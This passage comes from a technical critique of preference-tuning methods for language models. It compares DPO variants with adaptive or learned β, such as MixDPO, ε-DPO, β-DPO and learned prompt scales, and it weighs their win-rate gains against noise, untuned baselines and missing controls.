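| PRISM, Llama | 65.89% | 61.74% | 65.67% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 38.00% | 40.00% | 43.33% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 60.61% | 67.68% | 69.02% |
| HH, Pythia | 69.63% | 70.48% | 65.32% |
| HH, Llama | 75.33% | 71.00% | 76.83% |

On PRISM with Pythia, the setting behind the paper's headline result, the untrained distribution did better than the learned one. Averaged over all six settings, the learned distribution was ahead by 1.1 points.

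The same appendix gives a rough idea of how much of this is noise. Imai and colleagues also trained the distribution at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. If its optimiser works like the model's, the parameters can move by only about 0.01 over the whole run, which makes the training practically the same as the control. Yet the win rates of these near-identical runs typically differ by 3 points for the log-normal distribution and 7 for the Gamma.

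With that much noise, an average of six differences has a standard error of about 1.2 points for the log-normal version, so the 1.1-point advantage from learning could easily be chance. The learned version's average lead over DPO is 2.2 points, a little under two standard errors. Its leads in length-controlled win rate are similar, at about 1.3 points over the control and 2.8 over DPO. DPO also used a single, untuned β of 0.1, so a better fixed value might close the rest of the gap.

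The Gamma version's win rate rises much more on PRISM with Pythia, from 49.67% to 64.00%. Learning probably doesn't account for all 14 points, because the run at 10⁻⁵ already reached 58.67%, a gain of 9 points, with a distribution that barely moved.

### Sweeping β for ε-DPO and comparing it with newer methods

Lee and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on HH with both DPO and ε-DPO, at four values of β (0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5). They used PairRM, a small ranking model, to compare the responses with the ones annotators had chosen. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's best.

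The adaptive method still outperforms DPO when the fixed β is tuned with a sweep, at least on one small model. This is better evidence than the main results, which take DPO's scores from another group's training runs. But the sweep can't show whether the gain comes from choosing β for each pair or from changing the shared β during training.

*LSC-DPO* adjusts β to control the strength of the training signal. Its length-controlled win rate was 22.7% on Llama3-8B and 22.1% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 19.2% and 17.2% for DPO. It also beat β-DPO and ε-DPO, and β-DPO scored below ordinary DPO on both models. *LSC-DPO* reports that DPO's training signal faded over the run, while ε-DPO's partly recovered after an early decline. If this explains the gains, β is helping to control the pace of training, and the results are weak evidence on whether some annotators or prompts need a different β from others.

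### Reruns on HelpSteer3

Khorasani and colleagues reran several methods in one codebase, which removes many of the differences between research groups. They trained 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models on HelpSteer3 for 150 updates. They used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to compare each method's responses with DPO's on 800 prompts, so DPO scores 50% by definition. The last column shows the 8B models' length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 compared their answers with GPT-4-Turbo's.

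| Method | 1B against DPO | 8B against DPO | AlpacaEval, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| Log-normal MixDPO | 49.4% | 48.1% | 13.7% |
| β-DPO | 24.5% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| ODPO | 51.4% | 52.8% | 17.3% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% | 15.3% |

Most of the win rates against DPO have a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points, so these results don't show a clear difference between DPO and either MixDPO or ODPO. With the 8B model, SimPO, which uses the same slope for every pair, did better than any of these adaptive methods, except on AlpacaEval.

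The MixDPO result is weak evidence about learned distributions. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 150 updates can shift the typical β by only about 1.5%, so it stayed near its starting value of 0.1. The rerun therefore compared an essentially fixed spread of β values around 0.1 with the DPO model's single β of 0.05.

β-DPO's scores are so low that something clearly went wrong. The 8B model's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 8,445 characters, compared with 2,148 for DPO. One likely cause is the way the rerun adjusts β. Wu and colleagues' rule responds to the scaled margin β₀h, but the rerun uses h itself, which is 20 times larger when β₀ is 0.05. Their strength setting of 0.6 would be 0.03 on this scale, while Khorasani and colleagues tried only 0.2, 0.6 and 1. They chose 0.2, the lowest, but it still makes β react almost seven times as strongly as 0.6 does in the original rule.

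With that setting, β drops from 0.05 to its floor of 0.001 whenever a batch's average margin is about 5 below the running average. Very small coefficients have caused similar trouble elsewhere. *Less is More* (2025) ran DPO with β = 0.01 for two passes over 6,000 pairs, and the models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text. A plot of β during the rerun would show whether it reached 0.001.

The same version of β-DPO did reasonably well on HelpSteer2, where the 1B model beat DPO on 57.6% of 224 prompts, with an interval of 51.3 to 63.8%. The 8.7% result shows how badly an adaptive rule can fail when its strength is wrong, which matters for a method meant to make tuning easier. I wouldn't use it to judge β-DPO as Wu and colleagues designed it.

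DPO may not have been at its best either. Khorasani and colleagues searched three to eight options for most baselines but list no sweep of β for DPO, and they acknowledge that they didn't retune the baselines exhaustively. Still, the DPO model did improve on the untrained 8B model, beating it on 59.4% of prompts.

### The learned prompt scale and its control

The method that Khorasani and colleagues propose did much better. It combines offsets based on recorded strength, division by response length and a learned noise scale q for each prompt. To isolate the learned scale, they trained another 8B model with q fixed at 1 and everything else in the loss the same:

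| Method, 8B | 400 prompts | 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant scale | 62.0% | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, the learned-scale model beat the constant-scale one 57.7% of the time, with an interval of 54.3 to 61.0%. The method had been selected on the 400 prompts, so the larger set is a fair check. The learned-scale model's answers were slightly shorter than DPO's, so length is an unlikely explanation. Among the gains from varying sensitivity in this section, this one has the best support from a control.

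The benefit of a learned scale is less clear without division by length. For the 8B model, offsets with a constant scale scored 54.8% against DPO on the 800 prompts. Adding a learned scale gave 55.8% in the whole-residual version and 53.3% in the advantage-only version. The 1B model gained more, going from 50.6% to 55.9% in the whole-residual version and 56.9% in the advantage-only version.

The scale also probably doesn't work by capturing annotators' noise. Khorasani and colleagues trained a network to predict disagreement between annotators, but it was almost useless at that task. A 1B model trained with scales based on the network's output still scored 54.4% against DPO on the 800 prompts, and 55.1% with a second seed, close to the 55.9% of the final whole-residual version. These scales aren't random, because they depend on the content of the prompt, but they contain almost no information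 about disagreement.

The main results come from a single seed, and the comparison isn't matched on compute. For the 8B model, the five auxiliary models used to fit the scale took 1,133 updates in total, on top of the 150 for the final model. That many updates would have been enough for seven more DPO runs, and so for a proper sweep of β.
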